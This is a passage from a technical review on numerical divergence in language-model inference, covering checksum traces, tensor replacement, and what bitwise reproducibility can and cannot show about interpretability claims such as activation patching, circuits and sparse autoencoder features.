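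| tokens 1 to 4 | "are not in the" | "are not in the" |
| token 5 | "fold" | "pen" |

At the router, the sixth and seventh experts' scores were only 0.0034 apart in the unmodified run, and scores changed by up to 0.0145. For the first token, some logits changed by as much as 0.63, more than the top token's lead. The text stayed the same because the changes to the top two tokens' logits happened to widen the gap between them. The recorded tensors start at layer 2, but scheme B was active in every layer, so the tensors may have first diverged earlier.

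This case shows that a common debugging shortcut can mislead. AWS's *Debugging accuracy issues* advises engineers to look for a fault in the prompt pass if the first generated token is wrong, and in generation or the KV cache if only later tokens are wrong. Here the tensors already differed during the prompt pass, but the first wrong token was the fifth, so the advice would have led engineers to the wrong stage. AWS's *Accuracy Debugging Design* applies a similar rule to logits, which is safer because the first token's logits did differ.

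In a simpler test, Zhu changed only one sum, in layer 5. Under scheme B, swapping the first two outputs makes no difference, so the 720 orders give at most 360 results. All 360 produced different activations after the layer, but they led to only 11 different texts. With a Chinese prompt meaning "a friend called yesterday", 202 of the 360 continued with a company laying people off, 113 with a company hiring, and 45 with something else.

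The text often took many tokens to change. For each of 50 prompts, Zhu used the order that disturbed layer 5 most. The text had changed within 8 tokens for 12 prompts, within 16 tokens for 24 prompts and within 32 tokens for 36 prompts.

These are deliberate changes to one CPU program, so they don't show how often similar changes occur on real GPUs. Zhu also says the study ran no frozen-route control, which would force the changed run to use the reference run's experts. Without that control, we can't tell whether the switch from expert 225 to 143 caused the change to "pen" or was a side effect of differences that would have changed the word anyway.

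### What carries the difference to the next token

When two runs choose the same token, any difference in the next pass must come from what the program stored or from new rounding differences in that pass.

In Zhu's test, changing one sum in layer 5 left the next token the same but altered 131,444 of the 5.9 million numbers in the stored attention state. Zhu then added the difference between the two states to the unmodified run's state and let that run continue. For the next seven passes, its text and every recorded layer state, stored state and choice of experts matched the changed run bit for bit. The addition needed 64-bit precision, because FP32 reproduced only 10 of the 43 layers exactly.

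The match is expected, because a deterministic program must give the same results from the same state and input. It confirms that Zhu's list of stored tensors was complete and that one changed sum, carried forward in that state, was enough to change the later text. Zhu tested this for only one changed run.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares ordinary FP16 inference, which uses a KV cache, with a version that has no cache and recomputes every earlier token at each step. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 700 school math problems from GSM8K, with greedy decoding and two kinds of sampling. All 31,500 pairs of answers differed.

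They then measured how far apart the activations were in each layer. The difference grew by a factor of 105 in LLaMA-2 and 35 in Mistral from layer 0 to layer 1, but stayed nearly flat across all 26 layers in Gemma. They attribute the jump partly to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same keys and values and therefore the same rounding errors in them. This explanation doesn't fit well, because LLaMA-2-7B doesn't share keys and values but had the largest jump, and Gemma shares them but had no jump.

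The strongest part of the study is the FP32 control, in which no tokens differed across 600 problems per model. Switching to FP32 also reduced the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from about 0.11 to less than 0.0000001. Rounding therefore caused the differences in that experiment. But FP32 shrinks rounding errors everywhere, so the control can't show where the important ones arise.

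Chodavarapu and Xu also report differences in the main experiment that are too large for rounding to explain. The average KL divergence was between 10.7 and 12.8, about a hundred times the FP16 value in the control. A value of 10 means that the tokens one run favored were, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times less likely in the other. In Mistral, the two runs' activations after the first layer were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.015. A typical pair also differed at the first generated token, even though the reported activations for the prompt were identical, which should make the first logits identical too. Comparing the wrong positions, or texts that had already diverged, could produce these results, so the 100 percent figure needs an independent repeat.

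### Does a failed patch put the cause in the cache?

Chodavarapu and Xu tried to locate the difference by patching the residual stream, the running activations to which each block adds its output. At the first generation step, they copied activations from the cached run into the uncached run, first in single layers and then in all layers together. They reasoned that this should bring the two runs closer if the difference lay in the residual stream. With all layers patched, the average gap grew by 3 to 5 percent, so they concluded that the cause was in the KV cache. They acknowledge that they reached this conclusion by elimination and that nobody had patched the cache itself.

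The conclusion doesn't follow from the test. An uncached run recomputes all earlier tokens at every step, so it keeps nothing from the patched step except the token chosen there. Even a perfect patch would fix only one of the 32 measured steps. The residual stream and the cache also aren't independent, because the model computes every key and value from the residual stream. The shape of the computation is another possible cause. A cached pass processes one new token and an uncached pass processes a whole sequence, so the two can round differently even if the cached values are perfect.

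Khan and Kumar R separated these two causes in a related setting, speculative decoding, where a fast method guesses several tokens and the model checks them in one pass. That wider pass has a different shape from ordinary generation, and it also writes entries into the cache. They compared three combinations with ordinary one-token passes at 5,253 positions:

| Tokens in the pass | Passes that wrote the cache | Positions with a different top token |
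|---|---|---|
| several | one-token | 40 |
| one | wider | 42 |
| several | wider | 37 |

Either cause alone changed about as many tokens as both did together. The difference comes partly from the cache and partly from elsewhere.

They also tried to repair whole answers. Checking four guessed tokens at a time changed 61 of 100 answers. When the model redid uncertain tokens in one-token passes but kept the existing cache, 58 still differed. When it first rebuilt the generated part of the cache with one-token passes, none did. This experiment intervened directly on the cache, which the earlier study did not do, but it covers bfloat16 and speculative decoding, not FP16 with the cache on and off. The repair took 7.2 passes per token instead of 1.

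### Replacing a tensor to test a cause

A trace locates the first mismatch between two runs. To test whether that mismatch changes the answer, an engineer can copy the reference run's tensor into the candidate run there, let the rest of the program run normally, and see whether the candidate run now produces the reference answer.

AWS's *Tensor Replacement* describes a tool that makes such swaps on Amazon's Neuron chips:

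1. The engineer runs the reference model and saves the chosen tensor for every token position.
2. On each candidate pass, the tool looks up the saved rows for the positions in that pass and pads them to the right shape.
3. The model's code uses these rows instead of its own result.

If the candidate still picks a different token, the surrounding test inserts the reference token and continues, so the positions stay comparable. This technique is called teacher forcing. The engineer must add the replacement point to each model's code by hand, and fused kernels make this harder because they may not accept the tensor as an input.

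AWS's main example replaces the router's scores with saved ones, which would supply most of the control missing from the sheep experiment. If the scheme B run used the reference scores and produced "fold", the change in experts or their weights was necessary for the different word. If it still produced "pen", the other numerical differences were enough. The saved scores in AWS's example determine both which experts are chosen and how much each one counts, whereas a strict frozen-route control would fix only the choice.

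If replacing a tensor in the candidate run with the one from the reference run restores the reference answer, the difference in that tensor was necessary for the changed answer in that run. This doesn't yet identify the faulty operation, since replacing the final logits would also restore the token. The engineer still needs the input checksums to find the operation. To check the replacement procedure, the engineer can put the candidate's own tensor back in the same way, which should change nothing.

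A failed replacement is harder to interpret. Suppose A leads B by 0.30 in the reference run, two separate differences in the candidate run each reduce that lead, and their effects add up.

| Effect of the first mismatch | Effect of a later difference | A's lead in the candidate run | Lead after fixing the first | Lead after fixing the later one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.10 | **0.25** |
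| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | **0.10** | **0.10** |
| −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A positive number means that A, the reference token, wins. In the first row, the first mismatch is real but has almost no effect, and the later difference changes the token. In the last row, either difference is enough to change the token, so repairing only one doesn't restore A. An engineer who tried only one repair would wrongly rule out that operation as a cause.

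The last row is common in practice. In the speculative decoding test by Khan and Kumar R, the top token changed at 37 positions when both causes were present. Their counts imply that supplying the reference cache would restore the token at only 8 of these, and using the reference shape at only 4. At 27 of them, either cause alone was enough to change the token. At 19 other positions, one cause alone changed the token but the two together did not, so removing one difference could create a new error.

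Du and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to make bfloat16 and FP16 runs agree. A partial repair can make a run produce a third result that matches neither original. Recomputing only the last matrix multiplication in FP32, and only at near ties, raised the number of identical texts from 41 to 63 out of 100. When they extended FP32 to the normalization before that multiplication, the number fell to 44.

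An engineer should therefore also try the reverse swap, putting the candidate's tensor into the reference run. If the answer changes to the candidate's, that difference alone was enough to change the answer. If neither swap has an effect, the next step is to replace several tensors together, including the KV cache, and to do so for every token.

### When different text gives the same answer

The outcome of a replacement test depends on what counts as a changed answer. Khan and Kumar R extracted the chosen letter from answers to multiple-choice questions. In 192 pairs of answers, the texts differed and both named a letter, but the letter changed in only 2 of those pairs.

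Prefix caching reuses stored keys and values from earlier prompts with the same beginning. Verma also found that turning it on changed the text for 34 to 47 percent of GSM8K problems across three models, but moved average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right.

Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between bfloat16 and FP16, 19 of 100 GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in bfloat16 and ten only in FP16, so the total score changed by one point.

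## What can a trace prove about an interpretability result?

Engineers replace tensors to find out which numerical difference changed an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a model computes its answers, call the same technique activation patching. They copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. Both groups work with the internal tensors of particular runs, so a checksum trace can show that two labs studied the same numbers, but not that a paper's claims about what those numbers mean are correct.

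### Three kinds of claim

In the table, "backend" means the chip and software that ran the model.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What a matching trace adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is present, such as a direction in block 12 that stands for French text. | A classifier or learned dictionary finds the direction. | Both runs produced the same activations in block 12, on a named backend. | whether the direction stands for French or for something that often comes with it, and whether the model uses it |
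| A component matters. | Removing or replacing it changes the answer. | Both runs had the same state before the change and the same result after it. | whether it matters for other prompts, or for other ways of removing it |
| A circuit (a small set of connected components) carries out a task. | The set reproduces the model's answers when the rest of the model gets replacement signals. | The evaluation ran on the same tensors in both labs. | whether other sets work equally well, and whether this one also serves unrelated tasks |

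Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence for claims like these. They consider a feature's label weakly supported if it rests on a few selected examples, and better supported if it predicts when the feature is active on new examples, including near misses. For a claim about mechanism, they ask for controlled interventions and tests of alternative pathways. They also warn that a feature can recur across separately trained dictionaries without having the meaning its label gives it.

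A checksum cannot show what a tensor represents because it discards the tensor's content. For example, a simple classifier can look for a direction that separates the activations of 1,000 French sentences from those of 1,000 English sentences. Given only SHA-256 hashes of those activations, it would find no such direction, because the hashes for two French sentences are no more alike than those for a French and an English one.

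### Four gaps between a match and an explanation

When two programs agree on one input, that proves little about other inputs. The one-word prompt "hello", for example, can't expose a wrong rotation formula. Testing more prompts gives better evidence. If the weights, kernels and shapes are also the same, an engineer has good reason to expect the programs to match on further prompts.

Matching traces can show that two runs performed the same computation, but not that an explanation of it applies to other prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the most important 10 percent of neurons separately for each of 1,000 examples per task, in five models. Neurons selected for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9 percent of each example's selection. An explanation of one prompt in terms of single neurons would therefore mostly fail to carry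 over to the next prompt, even if every trace matched.

The first divergence also shows where two runs separate without identifying the mechanism. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *From Brewing into Resolution*, using tools that reveal more than checksums do. They gave a code model pairs of short programs that compute the same answer, one with a loop and one with the steps written out. At each layer, they tested whether a simple classifier could read the answer from the activation. They also moved the activation into a prompt without the code and tested whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer. Across their tasks, the classifier succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could produce the answer, and the two program forms separated during this interval. They note that such readings can locate the depth of a separation but cannot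 identify the operations that produce it. They needed further experiments to connect the separation to the late feed-forward layers in one condition.

A checksum trace would do worse here because the two programs are different texts, so their tensors already differ at the embedding lookup. Most experiments that compare two prompts have the same problem. The first divergence is informative only when the prompt is the same and something else has changed.

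After the runs diverge, most later tensors differ, so the trace cannot rank them by importance. A hash marks a mismatch whether or not the tensor affects the answer. A norm adds a rough size, but Du and colleagues' comparison of two number formats showed that size is a poor guide to importance. To rank components, a researcher has to intervene on them.

Finally, the instrumented run may differ from the one a company served. Interpretability tools often attach hooks to a research library, while the public service uses fused kernels in another engine. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, changing the engine shifted the results about as much as using 4-bit weights did. Researchers also tend to feed finished answers back in as prompts. When Qin and colleagues tested this with vLLM's default settings, it usually changed the logits.

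Integer arithmetic does not fully close this gap. Karim's integer engine scales each tensor by its largest value, so reading a text in one pass can give different bits from generating it token by token, though the top token never changed in Karim's test. Such differences are probably harmless for a strong feature, but they matter more when a claim depends on a near tie, such as a router's choice between two experts with nearly equal scores.

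### What exact repetition is good for

The case for traces is strongest for expert routing. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, two labs could find that different experts process the same text because their machines resolved near ties differently. Karim added a read-only hook to the integer engine that records the experts selected for each token at each layer. The hook doesn't change the output hash. For a fixed configuration and schedule, every backend Karim tested produced the same routing record. In one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a text with a narrow vocabulary used 28 of the 64 experts and a varied one used 52. Karim argues that identical records make the routing trustworthy as a measurement.

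That is right if the thing measured is Karim's integer program, but less certain if it is the published model. For example, an earlier build used the wrong value for epsilon, a small constant that prevents division by zero when normalization divides activations by their typical size. With epsilon set to 0.000001 instead of the published model's 0.00001, the build selected the same experts as the floating-point reference in only 45.5 percent of routing decisions. After the correction, 508 of 512 decisions agreed.

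The build with the wrong epsilon had already passed a repeatability test. Karim had split it across six machines in three locations, with two kinds of processor, and got the same hash as on a single machine. Yet the build made more than half of its routing decisions differently from the model it was supposed to reproduce. Karim reports the mistake and notes that a matching output hash does not prove that a model is correct.

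Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, treats reproducibility as a stack of separate claims. Bal tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few directions, or atoms, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each atom stands for one concept. Bal's program trains the autoencoders, writes the results to files and compares the files' SHA-256 hashes with stored ones. Three things broke the match:

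- **A timer.** The results file included the running time, so two runs with identical scientific results had different hashes.
- **Hidden parallelism.** The optimizer combined work on many tensors in a way that changed the order of additions, and one kind of threading was still uncontrolled.
- **Different builds.** The Windows and Linux packages of the same PyTorch version came from different compilers and used different mathematics libraries. Their last bits differed permanently.

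The different builds also changed a result. For a poorly trained autoencoder, the Linux run counted 18 recovered features, 3 of them inactive, while the Windows run counted 19, 4 of them inactive. The counts differed because one feature was close to a cutoff.

Bal now promises that the files will match byte for byte in one fixed Linux environment. Elsewhere, Bal promises that numbers will agree to within 0.01 percent and that the sensitive counts will differ by at most one. To check the tests for both promises, Bal corrupted results on purpose and confirmed that the tests failed.

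Bal also claims that byte-exact agreement across platforms is unavailable "by construction" for floating-point training. This is true of the standard PyTorch packages, but Verde's library gets identical bits on different hardware by fixing the order of additions. Bal hashed only finished results, so the hashes showed that the Windows and Linux runs differed but not where. A per-operation trace could have located the first difference.

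Traces could also help researchers check an intervention. Suppose someone edits one autoencoder feature inside a running model. The autoencoder reconstructs the activation h imperfectly, so inserting its output would mix the edit with the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a form that preserves the error:

```
h′ = h + D(z′ − z)
```

Here z holds the feature strengths, z′ the edited strengths and D the dictionary. If the researcher edits nothing, the added term is zero and every checksum should match that of an unedited run, unless adding zero turns a −0 into 0. If the researcher does make an edit, every tensor before the edited one should still match. A mismatch before that point would reveal a fault in the experiment, such as cached values left over from another prompt.

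### Perfect matches, silent features

Bal's audit also shows that a repeatable result can support a wrong interpretation. A common test counts a feature as recovered if one of the autoencoder's atoms has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a toy model whose true features were known, all 22 features passed this test in the well-trained autoencoder. Two of them had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, yet their atoms never became active in 500 samples that contained the feature.

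The toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. The autoencoder learns one atom for the line, and the atom responds only to the positive side. The atom therefore matches the feature on the negative side almost perfectly but never detects it. Forcing the atom on with a negative sign still raises that feature's output strongly, so a researcher could use the atom to steer the feature but not to monitor it.

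Bal's abstract gives a much higher failure rate, 77 percent, for features that pass the test in a poorly trained autoencoder. That figure is 17 of all 22 matches, but Bal's recovery score of 0.11 implies that only two or three of the 22 passed. In the later, deterministic rerun, 18 passed and 3 of those, or 17 percent, were inactive. Bal attributes the changed counts to different weights after retraining. The change is surprisingly large for the same configuration, which is a good reason not to apply results from one trained dictionary to another.

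Bal also tried a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Even with the similarity requirement lowered to 0.5, only 7 of 83 concepts passed, and one of those was inactive, so there were too few to estimate a rate.

### The patching illusion

A successful patch can point to a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace an activation along a single direction v of length 1. To patch from run A into run B, the researcher computes

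```
patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) v
```

where v·A is the amount of A along v. If run B then gives run A's answer, it is tempting to conclude that the model keeps the relevant information along v.

Their toy network copies its input x. It has three internal numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is zero for every input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1:

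| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The second patch takes the difference of 4 in h₁ and spreads it over h₁ and h₂. The network doubles the 2 that arrives in h₂, so the output rises by 4. This patch works as well as the one along h₃, but it acts through h₂, which is always zero in normal use. Every lab could reproduce the patched run bit for bit and draw the same wrong conclusion.

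Makelov and colleagues also report such directions in real models. In one task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. A direction in one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that that layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the toy network can also be seen as computing x − x + x. The algebra supports this, because

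```
2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃
```

and each of the three terms on the right equals x in normal use. On this view, the network has three copies of the input, two of which cancel, and the disputed patch replaces one of them: 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the test for illusions, which removes the part of v that doesn't affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. They apply it to h₃, which both sides accept as a good direction. Only 20 percent of the effect survives, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 40 percent for the disputed direction, so the test wrongly ranks it above h₃. They add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they expect to make the problem worse. With rescaling, however, the patching formula gives 5 for both directions, so the test can't distinguish them.

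The evidence from GPT-2 is also weaker than that from the toy example. Wu and colleagues report that patches in the feed-forward layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 normally solves 91.6 percent of the problems.

These objections to the test and to the GPT-2 evidence are fair, but a successful patch still doesn't show which route the model normally uses. The same three numbers fit two accounts of the network, so hashing them can't help anyone choose between the accounts. Makelov and colleagues recommend evidence beyond the final answer, such as experiments on how other components use the direction.

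### Many circuits for one task

Circuits have a similar problem, since a search can return different circuits for the same behavior. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a model sees a list of words, then the start of the list again, and has to continue it. They drew three samples of words from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control group, which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

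In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 38.5 percent of their combined connections when they came from the same band and 36.6 percent when they came from different bands. This small gap was statistically reliable, but it doesn't establish that the model processes rare and common words differently. Connections found in only one band helped the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as their own, and only 1 to 2 percent of them were stable across samples. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the same method detected the difference.

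A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on how strictly it was scored. Keeping every outgoing connection from each selected component, rather than only the connections that the search selected, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Li and Subramani found that the unit of analysis changes the conclusion too:

| Circuit made of | Typical share of each example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
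|---|---|---|
| attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components are stable but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but unstable. The circuit found also depends on the search method. The component circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

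Researchers usually compare circuits with a faithfulness score, which measures how close a circuit's output is to the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits also gets the better score. The better circuit was the one that reproduced more of the model's correct behavior or answers on new prompts. Across four search methods, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs.

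The score also depends on what replaces the signals outside the circuit. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. Geng and colleagues had generated circuits for this task by swapping random parts of a known circuit for others. The score was higher for the worse circuit in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros. Part of that increase only reflects disagreement between the two replacements, because the test of which circuit is better also uses activations from other prompts. Restoring some of the full model's signals reversed 96 of 100 selected wrong choices, which is stronger evidence that the replacements contributed to those errors.

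A lab could publish any of these circuits with a hash for every tensor, and another lab could reproduce it exactly. Neither lab could tell from the matching hashes that a new sample of words gives a circuit with mostly different connections. To find that out, they would have to repeat the search with other samples, methods and replacements.

### Provenance records that keep the activations

Some researchers record much more than hashes. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) introduced inference provenance graphs, in which each node is a neuron with its activation and each connection carries a weight from the model. This use of "provenance" differs from the sense of a record of which software and hardware produced a result. The researchers compared graphs from normal images with graphs from adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered to fool the model, and then changed or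 switched off suspicious neurons. Changes to a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55 percent on average.

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) used similar graphs to detect adversarial inputs. They stored the mean, norm and sparsity of each node's activations and trained a second network to classify the graphs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this network was more than 96 percent accurate for every attack when it was trained and tested on the same attack. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper describes as relatively strong, so subtler attacks may be harder to detect.

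Each image's graph takes up 0.5 to 2 megabytes. One 8-byte checksum for each of the network's 20 layers would take 160 bytes in total, but no classifier could detect an attack from those checksums, because hashing would make even a harmless change to one pixel look as large as an attack.

The graphs still don't prove a mechanism. NeuroTrace shows that adversarial inputs leave a recognizable pattern, but it doesn't show which part of the pattern causes the wrong answer. DeepProv intervenes on neurons, which is stronger evidence, but an edit can improve a model without revealing how the model normally works. A researcher could combine the two kinds of record by analyzing the graph and using hashes to confirm that another lab had rebuilt the same activations.

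### What reported hashes are worth to an outsider

If a company publishes hashes of its own run, an outsider learns very little from them alone, because the company could have hashed tensors from a different model or invented the values. A hash published early does serve as a commitment, since anyone can check whether tensors the company releases later match the published SHA-256 values. But a match doesn't prove that the advertised model produced the tensors.

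Checking that requires recomputing the run with the same weights and input, under the conditions that Cankaya lists. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they depend on an auditor with access or on a second provider, as in Verde.

Recomputing only a sample of operations takes less compute, but its chance of catching cheating depends on how many operations are wrong. Suppose a run has 1,225 operations and an auditor can recompute 50 random ones from their recorded inputs. If a tenth of the operations are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. If only one is wrong, the chance is 50/1,225, or about 4 percent, because the later operations correctly process the wrong tensor and would pass. Karim therefore describes sampling as future work and offers no protection yet against a dishonest server.

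The two exact-repetition projects also differ in how much an outsider can check now. Karim's preprint prints shortened hashes and leaves the full hashes, several checkpoint hashes and run logs for a later release. Bal has published the code and hashes, so a reader can check the values by rerunning the whole pipeline, which takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

### What to record, and the sentence it justifies

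Take an invented paper about the task with Mary and John. The researchers find a direction in block 20 of Qwen 3 4B, patch along it and see the model switch names. They should record the following:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 hashes of the weights and token IDs | which model and prompts they used |
| chip, software and kernel versions, number format, device layout, batch shapes, cache use, and whether the model read or generated the text | the backend and conditions of the run |
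| an order-sensitive hash, shape, data type, module path and token position for every traced tensor | whether a repeat produced the same internal numbers |
| hashes of the final logits with the recorder on and off | whether recording changed the result |
| traces of an edit that changes nothing and of the real edit | whether the edit affected anything before block 20 |
| the direction, the patching formula and the saved activations from block 20 | what the edit did, in a form that others can analyze |
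| results for every prompt, sample and control, including failures | how often the effect occurs and where it stops |
| hashes that a second group computed from the same weights and prompts | whether the match depends on the first group's word |

This record would not justify the sentence "Block 20 stores the order of the names." Patching along the direction could have opened a route that the model doesn't normally use. If the results came out well, the record would justify this one:

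> We used the listed weights, software and H100 GPU. Patching along the published direction in block 20 changed which name the model chose on 312 of the 400 listed prompts and left every tensor traced before the patch bitwise identical. A second group reran the experiment and got the same hashes.
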